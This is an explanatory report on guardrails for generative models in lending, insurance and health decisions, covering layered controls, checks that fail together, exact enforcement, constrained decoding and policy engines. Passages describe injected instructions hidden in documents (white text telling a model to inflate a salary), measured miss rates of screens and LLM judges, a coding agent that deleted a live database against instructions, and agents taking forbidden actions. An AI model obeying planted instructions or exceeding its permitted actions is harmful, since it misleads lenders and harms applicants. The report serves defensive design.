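# Enforcing guardrails on generative AI models in regulated decisions

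## How generative models enter regulated decisions

Banks, insurers, health plans and employers now use generative models, which produce text or other content, when making decisions about people. These are mostly large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting the next fragment of text. Given a folder of bank statements or a doctor's letter, a model can produce a table of figures, a summary, a recommendation or a finished letter to the customer. Any of these may be wrong and still read as well as a correct one. Firms therefore use guardrails, which are controls inside or outside the model that limit what it receives, produces or does. Examples include a line of code that rejects a negative income and a rule that a member of staff must approve each refusal letter before it goes out.

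This report covers consequential decisions, which have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as whether someone gets a loan, a job, a flat, an insurance policy or an operation. Firms automated many of these decisions with decision models long before language models existed. A decision model is a validated statistical model that predicts an outcome for an applicant, and the firm bases its decision on that prediction. The standard example is the credit scorecard, which adds up points for things like income and payment history and compares the total with a cut-off. "Validated" means that someone, usually not the person who built the model, has checked its predictions against what past borrowers later did.

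A scorecard takes a fixed list of inputs, does one job, and always produces the same score from the same inputs. A language model accepts free-form input, attempts whatever task it is given, and may answer the same request differently the second time. This is awkward for banks because their validation methods assume that a model's purpose can be specified. In *The do-it-all machine*, Xiao (2026) describes banks as racing to understand the risks of "multi-purpose bots".

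Lawmakers regulate these decisions because the person affected can rarely see how the firm reached its answer and bears most of the harm when the answer is wrong. Lenders, insurers and employers also have a long history of turning people away for their race or sex. In US credit, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act require lenders to notify people of adverse decisions and, in many cases, to give reasons. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) starts from this duty. In insurance, the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, told the New York State Assembly that its members want insurers' use of AI to comply with long-standing state law. The EU's AI Act classifies AI used in human resources as high-risk.

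The harm from wrong refusals is clearest in health insurance. Carroll (2025), in a presentation to US insurance legislators, cited figures from the health policy organisation KFF on people whose insurers had denied a claim: 26% had significant delays in treatment and 24% said their health declined. Carroll also cited KFF figures showing that in Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the US public scheme for older people, patients or doctors appealed 11.7% of refusals to authorise care in advance, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded. People tend to appeal the cases they expect to win, so that success rate can't be applied to all refusals. Fewer than one refusal in ten was reversed, but nobody appealed the great majority, so any errors among them could stand permanently.

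### From extracting facts to acting

A generative model can play five roles in a decision of this kind, in roughly rising order of influence.

The simplest use of a generative model is to extract facts, such as copying a monthly income or a date of surgery from a document into a field. US health insurers already use AI to pull information out of scanned clinical documents, according to *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025), a memorandum on a survey by sixteen state regulators. An advantage of extraction is that anyone can check the field against the page.

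Summarising documents gives the model more influence over the decision, because a summary omits information. The NAIC lists document summarisation among the uses of AI in settling claims. A claims handler who reads in a summary that a claimant "missed two appointments" can check that this happened, but has no reason to look for the hospital letter explaining why if the summary omits it.

A model that recommends also proposes an outcome, which a person or another system may accept or refuse. Business lending is moving this way. Banks let AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules, according to PYMNTS's *AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan* (2026). A bank's credit committee works from the loan memo, so a model that drafts it has a good deal of influence over a committee that reads little else.

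A model makes the decision when its output directly determines the outcome. *Accept or Deny?* (2025) evaluates how well and how fairly language models approve or refuse loan applicants when the same tabular data is presented in different text formats. This issue doesn't arise with a scorecard, which has no wording to vary. In practice, whether a model recommends or decides depends on the review its output receives before it affects the applicant. If a reviewer accepts every recommendation, the model is deciding, even if the documented process assigns the decision to the reviewer. Laws on automated decisions differ over how much influence a system must have to fall within their scope.

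Finally, a model can use tools to operate other software and take actions such as ordering a credit report, changing a customer's record, sending a letter or releasing money. Such systems are usually called agentic AI, which the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) defines as "autonomous agents capable of planning, tool use and iterative reasoning". Their mistakes take effect directly, sometimes before anyone has read the output. An agent's power over an applicant depends largely on which tools it has. An agent that can only request a missing bank statement has less power than a model that recommends refusal.

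Writing the explanation afterwards falls outside this ordering, because the model can no longer change the outcome, though it can misdescribe it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* treats one version of the task as translation. After a credit model has produced a decision and a standard statistical method has ranked the factors behind it, the language model has to restate that ranking without changing the order. If it fails, the applicant could get a letter that blames a short credit history when the main factor was existing debt, and may spend a year fixing the wrong problem.

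### A lender with 10,000 applications a month

An imaginary lender, described here with illustrative numbers, shows how these roles work in practice. It handles 10,000 personal loan applications a month, each with bank statements and letters from employers, landlords or the applicant. A generative model reads these documents and writes a case file containing the figures it found, a short summary and a draft letter to the applicant. A scorecard then uses the figures to set the outcome. The generative model therefore extracts, summarises and explains, but does not recommend, decide or act.

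Using a generative model only to fill in the case file for a scorecard is safer than the alternatives, but the scorecard uses only what that file contains. Suppose an applicant earns $2,400 a month and pays $990 a month on existing debts, and the scorecard deducts points when debt payments exceed 40% of income. If the model counts a one-time $900 transfer from her brother as income, the file shows $3,300 a month, and her debt payments appear to be 30% of her income instead of 41%. She keeps points she should have lost and may get a loan she cannot afford. An applicant whose second wage the model overlooks may instead lose points she should have kept and be refused a loan. In both cases the scorecard works as validated, but with a false income figure. How much influence a role gives the model is therefore a poor guide to the harm it can cause, since even a model in the least influential role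 can reverse a decision.

We assume, for illustration, that 2% of case files, or 200 a month, contain an error that could change the outcome, the terms or the reasons the applicant receives. A misspelt street name would not count. A real lender would have to measure its own rate, which would vary with the model, the quality of the scans and how strictly errors were counted. At 2%, about ten files with such errors go through every working day, among some 490 sound ones.

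Without guardrails, all 200 bad outputs reach the scorecard or the applicant. A guardrail can make two kinds of error: a miss, which lets a bad output through, and a false block, which stops a sound one. Each month, misses are possible on 200 files and false blocks on the other 9,800.

### What goes wrong

Five failures matter most for a firm in this position.

| Failure | How it looks at the lender |
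|---|---|
| Invented facts | The case file cites an employer's letter that the applicant never sent. |
| Unequal treatment | Two applicants with the same finances get different case files because one writes better English. |
| Inconsistent answers | The same statements, run twice, yield two different incomes. |
| Instructions hidden in documents | White text on a white page tells the model to report a higher salary, and the model complies. |
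| Use outside the approved purpose | A loan officer asks the document reader whether to approve the applicant. |

European insurers cited hallucinations, or invented facts, more often than any other generative AI risk in their responses to their EU supervisor, EIOPA (2026). In the Cambridge survey, 70% of financial firms named hallucinations and unreliable outputs as a top risk. These responses show what firms worry about, but they don't measure how often models hallucinate.

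Unequal treatment is harder to notice. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a model's responses to two versions of a loan request from a dental hygienist with an income of $55,816 and a credit score of 584, who wanted $3,064 for legal expenses. The model approved the version in flawless English and rejected the one with frequent grammatical errors, although the financial details were the same. It wrote that the credit score in the rejected version was "too low to approve", even though it had approved the other version with the same score. One pair of answers can't establish a rate of bias, but it shows that a reviewer who reads only the model's stated reasons, and finds them sensible, learns little about what caused the decision.

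People can use a model outside its approved purpose even when nothing is wrong with the model. Rosanes (2026), in *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it*, reported an index in which 60% of US health payers had employees using shadow AI, meaning tools their employer had not approved. Guardrails built around an approved system do not apply to text that an employee pastes into a different one.

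### What regulated firms use the models for now

Adoption is wide but, by most accounts, shallow. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms, and published the results in April 2026. Of the financial firms, 71% were adopting generative AI at some level, and 54% were at least piloting AI of some kind in credit risk and underwriting. The most common uses of AI were internal, such as process automation and software development. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) takes its 86% figure from the October survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. That figure also covers AI in general, so it is weak evidence about the use of language models in particular.

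European insurers are the best-documented case for generative models. Nearly two-thirds of the 347 companies that answered EIOPA's survey used them, though most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. About 64% of the reported uses were back-end tools, including data extraction from medical reports and assistants for underwriters. With most of these tools, a person still makes the decision. The other 36% were customer-facing applications such as chatbots.

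Generative models appeal to American lenders because they can speed up lending. Customers Bank, a Pennsylvania lender, said it usually took 30 to 60 days to close a commercial loan, and PYMNTS's *Customers Bank Uses AI to Close Commercial Loans in 7 Days* (2026) describes a pilot that cut this to a week. The mortgage lender Pennymac is using generative tools from Amazon Web Services to modernise borrowing, according to Computer Weekly's *US mortgage provider moves beyond ‘superficial AI integrations’* (2026).

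Health insurers now use AI closer to the decision itself, in choosing which treatments to approve in advance, as PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026) reports. The regulators' survey that Humphreys summarised in May 2025 found that 52 of 76 companies selling individual major medical plans were using AI, or planning or exploring its use, to approve requests for prior authorisation. Only 9 reported the same for denials. The survey counted ordinary regression models as AI, so the number of generative systems must be smaller, perhaps much smaller. The gap between 52 and 9 suggests that insurers are much more willing to automate approvals than denials. This protects patients only partly, because requests the system does not approve must wait for a person who can approve them. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports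 that doctors and patients complained of errors and delays in Medicare's own trial of AI for preapproving services.

There is comparatively little evidence on employment. In the Cambridge survey, 71% of the financial firms most advanced in AI used it in human resources and workforce management, compared with 36% of the rest, the widest gap for any use. But that category includes much more than hiring.

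Estimates of agent use differ widely, partly because surveys count different things. The Cambridge survey found that 52% of financial firms were piloting or deploying agentic AI. DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026) puts the agentic share of uses reported by European insurers at about 9%, or 84 of 957. A bank testing one agent alongside fifty ordinary tools would count as an adopter in the Cambridge survey, but by the insurers' measure only one of its 51 uses would be agentic. The Cambridge sample also contains more fintechs than traditional institutions, and fintechs adopt agents faster. The lower figure is probably the better guide to how much of a regulated firm's work agents do today.

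Few of these firms built the model they rely on. In the Cambridge survey, 63% of financial firms ran internal workflows on external foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI and Google supply. This splits responsibility between a provider, which develops or supplies the model or system, and a deployer, which uses it in its own decisions. The imaginary lender is a deployer, so it can test the model and put guardrails around it but cannot see how the provider trained it.

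US supervisors have started asking in routine examinations whether a bank's AI can reach data beyond its authorised limits, whether the bank can shut it down, and whether vendors meet the bank's own standards, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. Federal guidance on model risk, which banks use to validate scorecards, does not cover generative AI. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a separate framework for what the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) calls banks' use of super intelligence "in normal-course business activities".

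## The layers of control from input to decision

A lender can place guardrails at many points between an applicant's documents and the decision. Most firms use several so that the failure of one does not cause harm, a principle called defence in depth. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of nuclear plants, which have monitoring and emergency plans as well as reliable reactors. According to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), companies that deploy generative models have settled on a similar combination of input checks, output checks and controls on agents, but its assurances are "primarily empirical". Firms know how these guardrails performed on the errors they tested, but have no proof that they will catch others.

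The earlier income error, in which the model counted a one-time $900 transfer from the applicant's brother as income and reported $3,300 a month, shows what each layer can catch. Eight layers cover her case. The first two are in place before she applies, and the log runs alongside all the others.

| Layer | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Any text the model receives | A response or a refusal |
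| System instructions | The lender's standing orders, plus the applicant's documents | A response that usually follows those orders |
| Input screening | Documents and typed requests | The same material, a masked version or a rejection |
| Limits on retrieval and data access | The model's search of the lender's records | Only the records it may use for this application |
| Output checks | The draft case file | A file that is accepted, redone or sent to a person |
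| Limits on actions | A proposed action, such as sending a letter | The action or a refusal |
| Human approval | The case file, ideally with its sources | Approval, correction or rejection |
| Log | A record from every other layer | A history of the decision |

### One application, eight layers

The provider's training teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. This protects against the crudest misuse, such as a request for an insulting refusal letter. But the provider trained the model for many customers and doesn't know which deposits this lender counts as income. A lender that rents the model can't change this layer, but one that runs an open model, whose parameters anyone can download, can retrain it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) warns that such retraining can remove safeguards as well as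 add them.

System instructions are text that the lender writes and the model receives with every application. They describe the task and help keep the model to its approved purpose. An instruction to count only regular wages might well have prevented the $900 error, but nothing outside the model enforces it. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a coding agent that deleted a live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. Baracaldo also counts a model, its training and its instructions as a single layer of defence, so the lender has fewer separate layers than the table shows.

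Input screening checks documents and requests before they reach the model. It can reject a loan officer's off-topic question, mask account numbers, or catch instructions in white text to report a higher salary. The applicant's bank statement is genuine and contains nothing suspicious, so it passes.

An input screen also misses anything the model fetches later. Darapaneni and colleagues simulated an insurer's assistant, using detection rates they chose for illustration. With only the model's own training as a defence, 80% of instructions hidden in retrieved documents succeeded, and an input screen cut that only to 76%. An output screen brought it to 42%. The largest improvement, to 4.2%, came from also splitting the work between two models, one that reads outside documents but cannot act, and one that can act but never reads them.

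The model may also search the lender's records. Access limits determine what that search can return, and they keep out records such as the statement of another customer with a similar name. Input and output screens do this poorly because one customer's bank statement looks like any other. In the same simulation, every unauthorised retrieval got past the model's training and both screens, but only 2% got past access control on individual documents. A firm can label each document with who may read it and filter the search by those labels, keep separate stores for separate groups, or search everything and then discard what the user isn't allowed to see. Darapaneni and colleagues consider discarding afterwards insufficient on its own for regulated data, since the store has already released the record by then. None of these methods helps with the $900 transfer, because it is in the applicant's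 own file, which the model is supposed to read.

Output checks examine the draft case file before the scorecard uses it. Some test its form, such as whether income is a positive number. Others test its groundedness, meaning how well the source documents support it, and these are the main automatic defence against invented facts. The $3,300 figure would pass a form check because it is a positive number in the right field. A groundedness check could easily accept it too, because both the wages and the transfer appear in the bank statement.

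A groundedness check can also accept an answer that leaves out something important. Darapaneni and colleagues describe an assistant telling a claims officer that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater, although one clause excludes it. If the search never found that clause, the answer agrees with all the retrieved text, so the check can accept it.

If the model can operate other software, limits on actions determine which of its requests are carried out. The code that enforces these limits runs outside the model, so it still works when the model is mistaken or manipulated. At this lender, the model may write to the case file but may not send letters or release money. The code therefore allows the model to enter $3,300 in the income field, whether or not that figure is right.

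A person who approves the file can notice things that no rule anticipates. If they open the bank statement, they may see that the $900 arrived only once, from someone with the applicant's surname. They are unlikely to catch this from the case file alone, because nothing in it looks odd.

The log helps the lender investigate mistakes but does not prevent them. If the applicant falls behind on the loan, the lender will want to know why it approved her and whether other files contain the same mistake. Until then, the record of her application looks like the record of a correct one. Running times and costs are not enough to answer these questions, so Darapaneni and colleagues would also record which documents the model retrieved, which versions of the model and its instructions were in use, what each check concluded, and who approved the output and why. With this record, the insurer can tell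 whether its search missed the exclusion clause or the model ignored it, and therefore which team should fix the fault.

A complete log is also a new store of personal data. The same paper suggests keeping only a coded fingerprint of most content. The firm would keep the full text where a check stopped or referred the output, or where the firm stored, sent or relied on it. Baracaldo adds that systems should report failures with standard codes, as websites do with "404" for a missing page.

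### The Singapore banks' handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) covers more controls than apply to any single application. Ten banks, including DBS, HSBC and JPMorgan Chase, based it on more than thirty uses in their own organisations. The consultancy Accenture and the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, supported the work. The handbook is dated May 2025, but the association published it on 24 March 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management*. It is guidance, and each bank chooses the controls that fit the risk of each use.

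The handbook sets out nine approaches. Enterprise controls apply to every use of generative AI in a bank, while system controls apply to one system at a time. System controls are either technical (changes to or tests of the technology) or procedural (routines that staff follow).

| Approach | What the bank does | Level | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise governance and training | Sets policies and roles, lists all AI uses, ranks their risks and trains staff | Enterprise | Moderate |
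| Filtering and control | Screens inputs and outputs and adjusts the model's settings | System, technical | Lower |
| Customised model design | Retrains the model, connects it to trusted documents or picks a smaller one | System, technical | Higher |
| Red teaming | Tries to provoke harmful or false outputs | System, technical | Moderate |
| Prompt design | Writes standard instructions and examples | System, technical | Lower |
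| Monitoring and validation | Measures outputs against a standard before and after launch | System, process | Moderate |
| Human-in-the-loop moderation | Has staff check some or all outputs | System, process | Moderate |
| User feedback and iterative improvement | Collects reports of errors and acts on them | System, process | Lower |
| User transparency and consent | Tells users about the AI and its limits | System, process | Lower |

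Several of these approaches do not act on individual loan applications. Governance determines whether the lender builds a document reader, and the Association of Banks in Singapore advises banks to drop any use they cannot afford to run responsibly. Red teaming finds weaknesses for someone to fix later.

The ten banks left four risks, including data leakage and weak control over outside suppliers, to other committees, so the catalogue doesn't cover them. None of its nine approaches focuses on which records a model may retrieve or which actions it may take, so a bank building an agent needs further guidance. The handbook also allows the main model to check its own outputs, depending on cost and performance. Baracaldo advises against this because an attack that works on the model can work again when the model checks itself.

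One of the handbook's two case studies, on extracting and summarising documents, closely matches the imaginary lender. The banks rate the risk by how the output will be used. Summaries for everyday office work may carry very little risk, while extraction for underwriting (assessing whether and on what terms to lend) is high-risk. The banks suggest setting the model's temperature, which controls how much its wording varies, to zero and instructing it to cite its sources. Where the risk justifies it, a screening tool can compare the meaning of each summary with that of the source and have the model redo summaries that differ too much. Before launch, testers should check that summaries stay accurate when a user's question hints at a particular answer. After launch, experts should check a sample, and for very high-risk uses a member of staff should confirm every extracted figure.

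Only the last of these measures, confirming every figure, is likely to catch the $900 error. A temperature of zero makes the model more consistent, so it may repeat the same mistake each time. A similarity score would barely change, because a summary with the wrong income uses almost the same words as one with the right income. At an assumed six minutes per file, however, confirming every figure in 10,000 files a month would take 1,000 hours, or the work of six or seven full-time staff.

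### What guardrail toolkits provide

A lender can use existing software for some of these controls. An early example was NeMo Guardrails, a free, open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The paper *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) distinguished rails that a provider embeds in a model through training from "programmable" rails that a developer adds around it. The toolkit sat between the user and the model. For each message, it prompted the model for a short standard description of what the user wanted, then searched for a matching script. The script determined the next step, such as declining to discuss politics, and the model generated the next step only if no script matched.

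The rails were only partly independent of the model, because it interpreted the messages and carried out the safety checks. In the 2023 tests, a fact-checking rail that used a model to judge whether the evidence supported an answer was right 80% of the time. Checks on both inputs and outputs raised the share of harmful requests that a model from that period blocked from 93% to close to 99%. With these checks, the model also blocked 2% of helpful requests. Rebedea and colleagues advised against relying on the toolkit alone, especially for safety.

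Toolkits now cover more of the path from input to decision. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists rails for inputs, retrieved documents, the course of a conversation, calls to other software, and outputs, with input and output rails the most common. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a groundedness check and filters for harmful content, banned topics, particular words and personal data. It also sells a check that uses formal logic to test text against a customer-defined policy. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* presents the check's explanation of each verdict as an advantage over ordinary filters. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the results depend on how well the customer defines the policy. If a lender's policy doesn't state that income excludes one-time transfers,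 the check would approve the $3,300 without making a logical error.

Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining toolkits, starting with exact filters that take little compute, followed by a trained classifier and then checks on business rules and format. They would use a cloud service only where the law allows the data to leave the firm.

### How much each added check is worth

Stacking checks looks powerful because miss rates can multiply. Suppose the lender adds three output checks that each miss 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, meaning that an error that gets past one check is no more likely to get past the next, only 0.8% of errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three, or about 2 of the 200 bad case files a month.

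Suppose that half of the 200 errors resemble the $900 transfer, where every figure appears in the documents and only the interpretation is wrong. None of the three checks can detect these errors, and the 80% detection rate came from tests on errors that they can detect. All 100 undetectable errors get through, along with about one of the others, leaving 101 bad files instead of 2. Testing the checks on all kinds of error would not fix the calculation. Each check would then have a miss rate of 60%, and multiplying the three rates would predict 43 bad files, less than half the true number.

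False blocks, by contrast, increase with each added check, because any one check can stop a file. If each of the three checks independently blocks 1% of the 9,800 sound files, together they stop about 291. Staff would then receive about 390 stopped files a month, only 99 of which contain an error. A fourth check of the same kind would catch less than one more bad file a month and stop about 95 more sound ones.

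Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often real checks miss the same bad actions. The test used 1,119 actions that an AI agent might propose, of which a good control should block 560. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the bad actions. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. The rules alone missed 13.4%, but the rules and one of those judges together missed only 1.3%, about what independent errors would produce. If the lender's 200 bad files followed the same pattern, about ten would get past the two judges, but only two or three would get past the rules and one judge.

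Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would do equally well. If each judge misses 10.5%, two independent judges would together miss 10.5% squared, or 1.1%. The two judges together missed 5.2%, which is 10.5% raised to the power of about 1.3, so they are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers. Using judges from different companies helped little.

These miss rates count a referral to a person as a catch. One judge had a miss rate of 1.4%, but it referred 47 of the 560 bad actions, and counting those as misses raises the rate to 9.8%. The higher figure is more appropriate for a lender whose reviewers approve almost everything they receive.

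A check's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other checks. When Yang gave the rule layer extra rules for cloud computing, that layer's misses fell by a fifth, but the full stack caught nothing new because the judges were already catching those cases. The original rules also missed 53% of the actions in a set they were not written for. The test did not include an attacker who adapted to the defences, and it did not establish that rules and judges are fully independent.

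Checks can share a weakness because of their training data, even if their technology differs. Darapaneni and colleagues point out that two classifiers trained mainly on English may both fail on the same text in another language. At the lender, an error in reading an employer's letter in Spanish could then pass every check, and the missed errors would mostly affect applicants whose documents are not in English.

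The lender should therefore choose layers that fail for different reasons. For the $900 error, it could compare the income in the case file with the salary in the employer's letter. That comparison fails when the letter is missing or forged, but does not depend on how the model interpreted the bank statement. If the comparison caught 80 of the 100 errors that the other three checks cannot detect, and no others, about 21 bad files a month would get through instead of 101.

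## Rules that software can enforce exactly

Software can enforce a few rules with no misses and no false blocks. For example, a lender can guarantee to a supervisor that no case file contains a negative income. Other checks are less reliable. Comparing a case file with an employer's letter catches only some errors, and a lender can only estimate how many of its summaries leave out something important. It helps to know which rules software can enforce exactly before writing them down.

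### When a perfect guard exists

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, prove which rules software can enforce exactly. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden outputs. A policy is decidable if a single algorithm can determine, in finite time, whether any given output is in that set. A list of banned phrases is decidable because a program can search for each phrase. A ban on computer programs that would ever delete a file is undecidable because no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will delete one.

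Their first theorem covers a model that can produce any finite string of text. For such a model, a perfect guard, meaning one with neither misses nor false blocks, exists whenever the policy is decidable and cannot exist when it is undecidable. In symbols, let S be the set of all finite strings, B the forbidden ones, and Out(G) the strings that a model G can produce. A guard is a computable function F that takes a prompt u and an output w, and returns 1 to block or 0 to pass. If Out(G) = S, then

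> B is decidable if and only if some guard F has F(u, w) = 1 exactly when w ∈ B, for every prompt u and every output w that G can produce from u.

If an algorithm decides B, it can serve as a perfect guard. Conversely, if a perfect guard exists, an algorithm can decide B. Given any string w, the algorithm runs the model on each combination of prompt and random choices in turn until the model produces w. This search must end because the model can produce every string. The algorithm then gives that prompt and w to the guard, whose output shows whether w is forbidden. An undecidable policy therefore cannot have a perfect guard.

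A guard for an undecidable policy must be wrong about infinitely many strings. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could list the exceptions and correct them, which would again decide B. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

Amer and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem counts strings and sets no lower limit on average error. For any given pattern of use, a finite set of outputs accounts for nearly all of the probability, so a guard could pass the permitted outputs in that set, block everything else and almost never stop a permitted one. A low average error does not protect against an attacker who searches for the exceptions. The theorem does not apply to a model with a maximum output length, because such a model has only finitely many possible outputs. A perfect guard for it exists in principle, although no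 general method can construct that guard from the length limit. Software can also perfectly block a named action, such as sending a letter, if it observes every action and can stop each one.

For a lender, the fact that a statement's truth depends on the applicant is usually a bigger obstacle than undecidability. The theorem treats a policy as a fixed set of strings, but "her monthly income is $3,300" is true of one applicant and false of another, so software can't check it by inspecting the sentence alone. Software can exactly enforce rules about form, membership of a list or named actions. For rules about meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the use and the attacker it assumes.

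| Rule at the lender | What can enforce it exactly | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The letter gives only approved reasons | A closed list | Whether the reason is true of the applicant |
| The file cites only documents in the applicant's folder | A list built from that folder | Whether the document supports the figure |
| Income lies between set limits | A range check | Whether the figure is right |
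| No letter leaves without staff approval | Code that controls the sending tool | Whether the member of staff read it |

### Limiting what the model can write

Constrained decoding prevents a model from producing text in the wrong form. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick the next token. Constrained decoding adds a grammar, a formal description of the permitted outputs. A program works out which tokens could still lead to a permitted output, then masks the others by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their probability zero.

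If A is the set of allowed tokens and s(v) is the score of token v, each allowed token v has probability exp(s(v)) / Σ exp(s(a)), where the sum runs over every token a in A. *Earley-Driven Dynamic Pruning for Efficient Structured Decoding* (2025) gives an example from JSON, a standard data format. After an opening brace, the only valid tokens are a quotation mark, which starts a field name, and a closing brace, which leaves the record empty.

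Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every finished output fits the grammar, because each step keeps the text completable and the mask allows the end marker only when the text is complete. However, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decode-Time Grammars* that masking does not ensure that the model ever finishes. A case file that hits a length limit can still break off halfway through a field. Masking also does not ensure that what the model writes is correct.

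Masking can also change which permitted answer the model gives. Suppose a lender approved only two reasons, "existing debt" and "insufficient income", but the model most often writes unapproved phrases such as "insufficient documents". With probabilities from a proof by Alpay and Senturk, the model starts with "existing" 60% of the time and "insufficient" 40% of the time. Without a mask, it adds "debt" after "existing" 10% of the time, and "income" after "insufficient" only 1% of the time, so one in sixteen of the approved reasons it writes is "insufficient income". The mask allows both first words and then forces the approved ending, so 40% of the letters would give "insufficient income" as the reason. A lender can avoid much of this distortion by giving each reason a single-token code, so that the model chooses between whole reasons in one step.

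Masks slow generation modestly. Zhang and colleagues' method reduced speed by 17.3% on average. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) describes a method that does most of the computation in a preparatory stage, and reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

Most firms write a schema, which lists the fields of a record and the type of value each may hold, and the provider's software converts it into a grammar. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* guarantees that responses will follow the schema, but limits what the schema may contain. On AWS, a schema can restrict a field to a fixed list of values or a text pattern, but it can't set minimum or maximum numbers or text lengths. A lender using AWS can therefore require income to be a number, but needs separate code to reject an income of minus $3,300.

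A complicated schema may not work at all. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on demanding documents. Valid outputs fell from 51% when the schema was in the prompt to 37% when the providers' software enforced it. All three providers rejected the schema for CVs, and a 369-field schema for company accounts produced no valid output with either method. A lender would do better with several short records than with one covering the whole application.

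The software can also fill a closed list while the model is running. Zhang and colleagues did this for names in computer code, so that a database query could mention only columns that existed. In one of their tests without this restriction, all 90 queries named a column that did not exist. The lender could use the same method to restrict citations to the documents in the applicant's folder. The model then could not cite an employer's letter that the applicant never sent, though it could still cite the wrong bank statement.

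### Valid records with wrong values

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measured how often well-formed records are also correct. It gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, with step-by-step reasoning switched off where possible. The best model got 83.0% of values exactly right on ordinary text and 67.2% on PDFs that another program had already converted to text. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, produced valid records 99.3% of the time but got every field right in only 46.9% of them. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer was "American", so a lender could tolerate some of these errors. Newer models may do better, but their remaining mistakes would still pass a schema check.

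Requiring a small model to answer directly in a schema can make its answers less accurate. In one experiment from *The Constraint Tax* (2026), small models restricted to an answer-only schema produced valid records 99% of the time but correct answers only 26.8% of the time. Adding a field for a rationale raised accuracy to 36.5%, and delaying the constraint raised it to 40.7%. A firm that monitored only validity would see almost no difference between these designs. *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows* (2026) recommends reporting validity and correctness separately because its automated scoring still flagged many valid records in extraction and compliance tasks.

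Ordinary code can catch some wrong values by comparing fields. If the model lists every transaction on a bank statement, the opening balance plus deposits minus withdrawals must equal the closing balance. This check would expose an overlooked second wage, unless another mistake cancelled it out.

A similar rule could exclude the $900 transfer from the applicant's brother. The model would list the deposits, and code would count as income only those that arrived from the same payer in each of the last three months. This would give the correct income of $2,400. But the rule would also exclude the salary of someone who changed jobs last month. Code can apply this definition perfectly, but the definition only approximates what the lender wants to know.

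### Limiting what the model can do

If a model can use tools, the lender can check each action just before it happens. The usual method is a policy engine, a program that compares each proposed action with a set of written rules and allows or refuses it. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) built one in Lean, a language for writing programs and computer-checked proofs about them, and proved that the engine allows an action only when the rules do.

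The engine's policies contain permits, requirements and forbids. It allows an action if at least one permit covers it, every relevant requirement holds, no forbid applies, and every rule has the data it needs to run. It blocks anything else by default. Rules can also refer to earlier events, such as whether the customer has confirmed this exact change.

Suppose the imaginary lender lets its model ask applicants for missing documents. A permit rule would allow requests on open applications. Requirements could make the model search the folder first and limit it to two requests a month. A forbid rule would block it from releasing money. The engine would check these conditions against the lender's own records, so a sentence hidden in a bank statement claiming that staff had approved a payment would not change its decision.

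Limits on amounts work the same way. In Sankar and colleagues' example, an account has spent 60 units of a 100-unit budget and the model proposes to spend 70 more, so the engine refuses. If the task allows a smaller amount, a separate search can then find 40 and prove that it would be acceptable. When Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 refusals caused by the values in an action, this search found an acceptable change for 88.

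Sankar and colleagues tested the engine with five models on simulated customer service for shops, airlines and phone companies. The models carried out at least 33 actions that the formal rules forbade without the engine, and none with it. But the formal rules covered only part of the original written policy, so a language model acting as judge still found breaches of that policy in 5.6% of conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, so the 5.6% is approximate.

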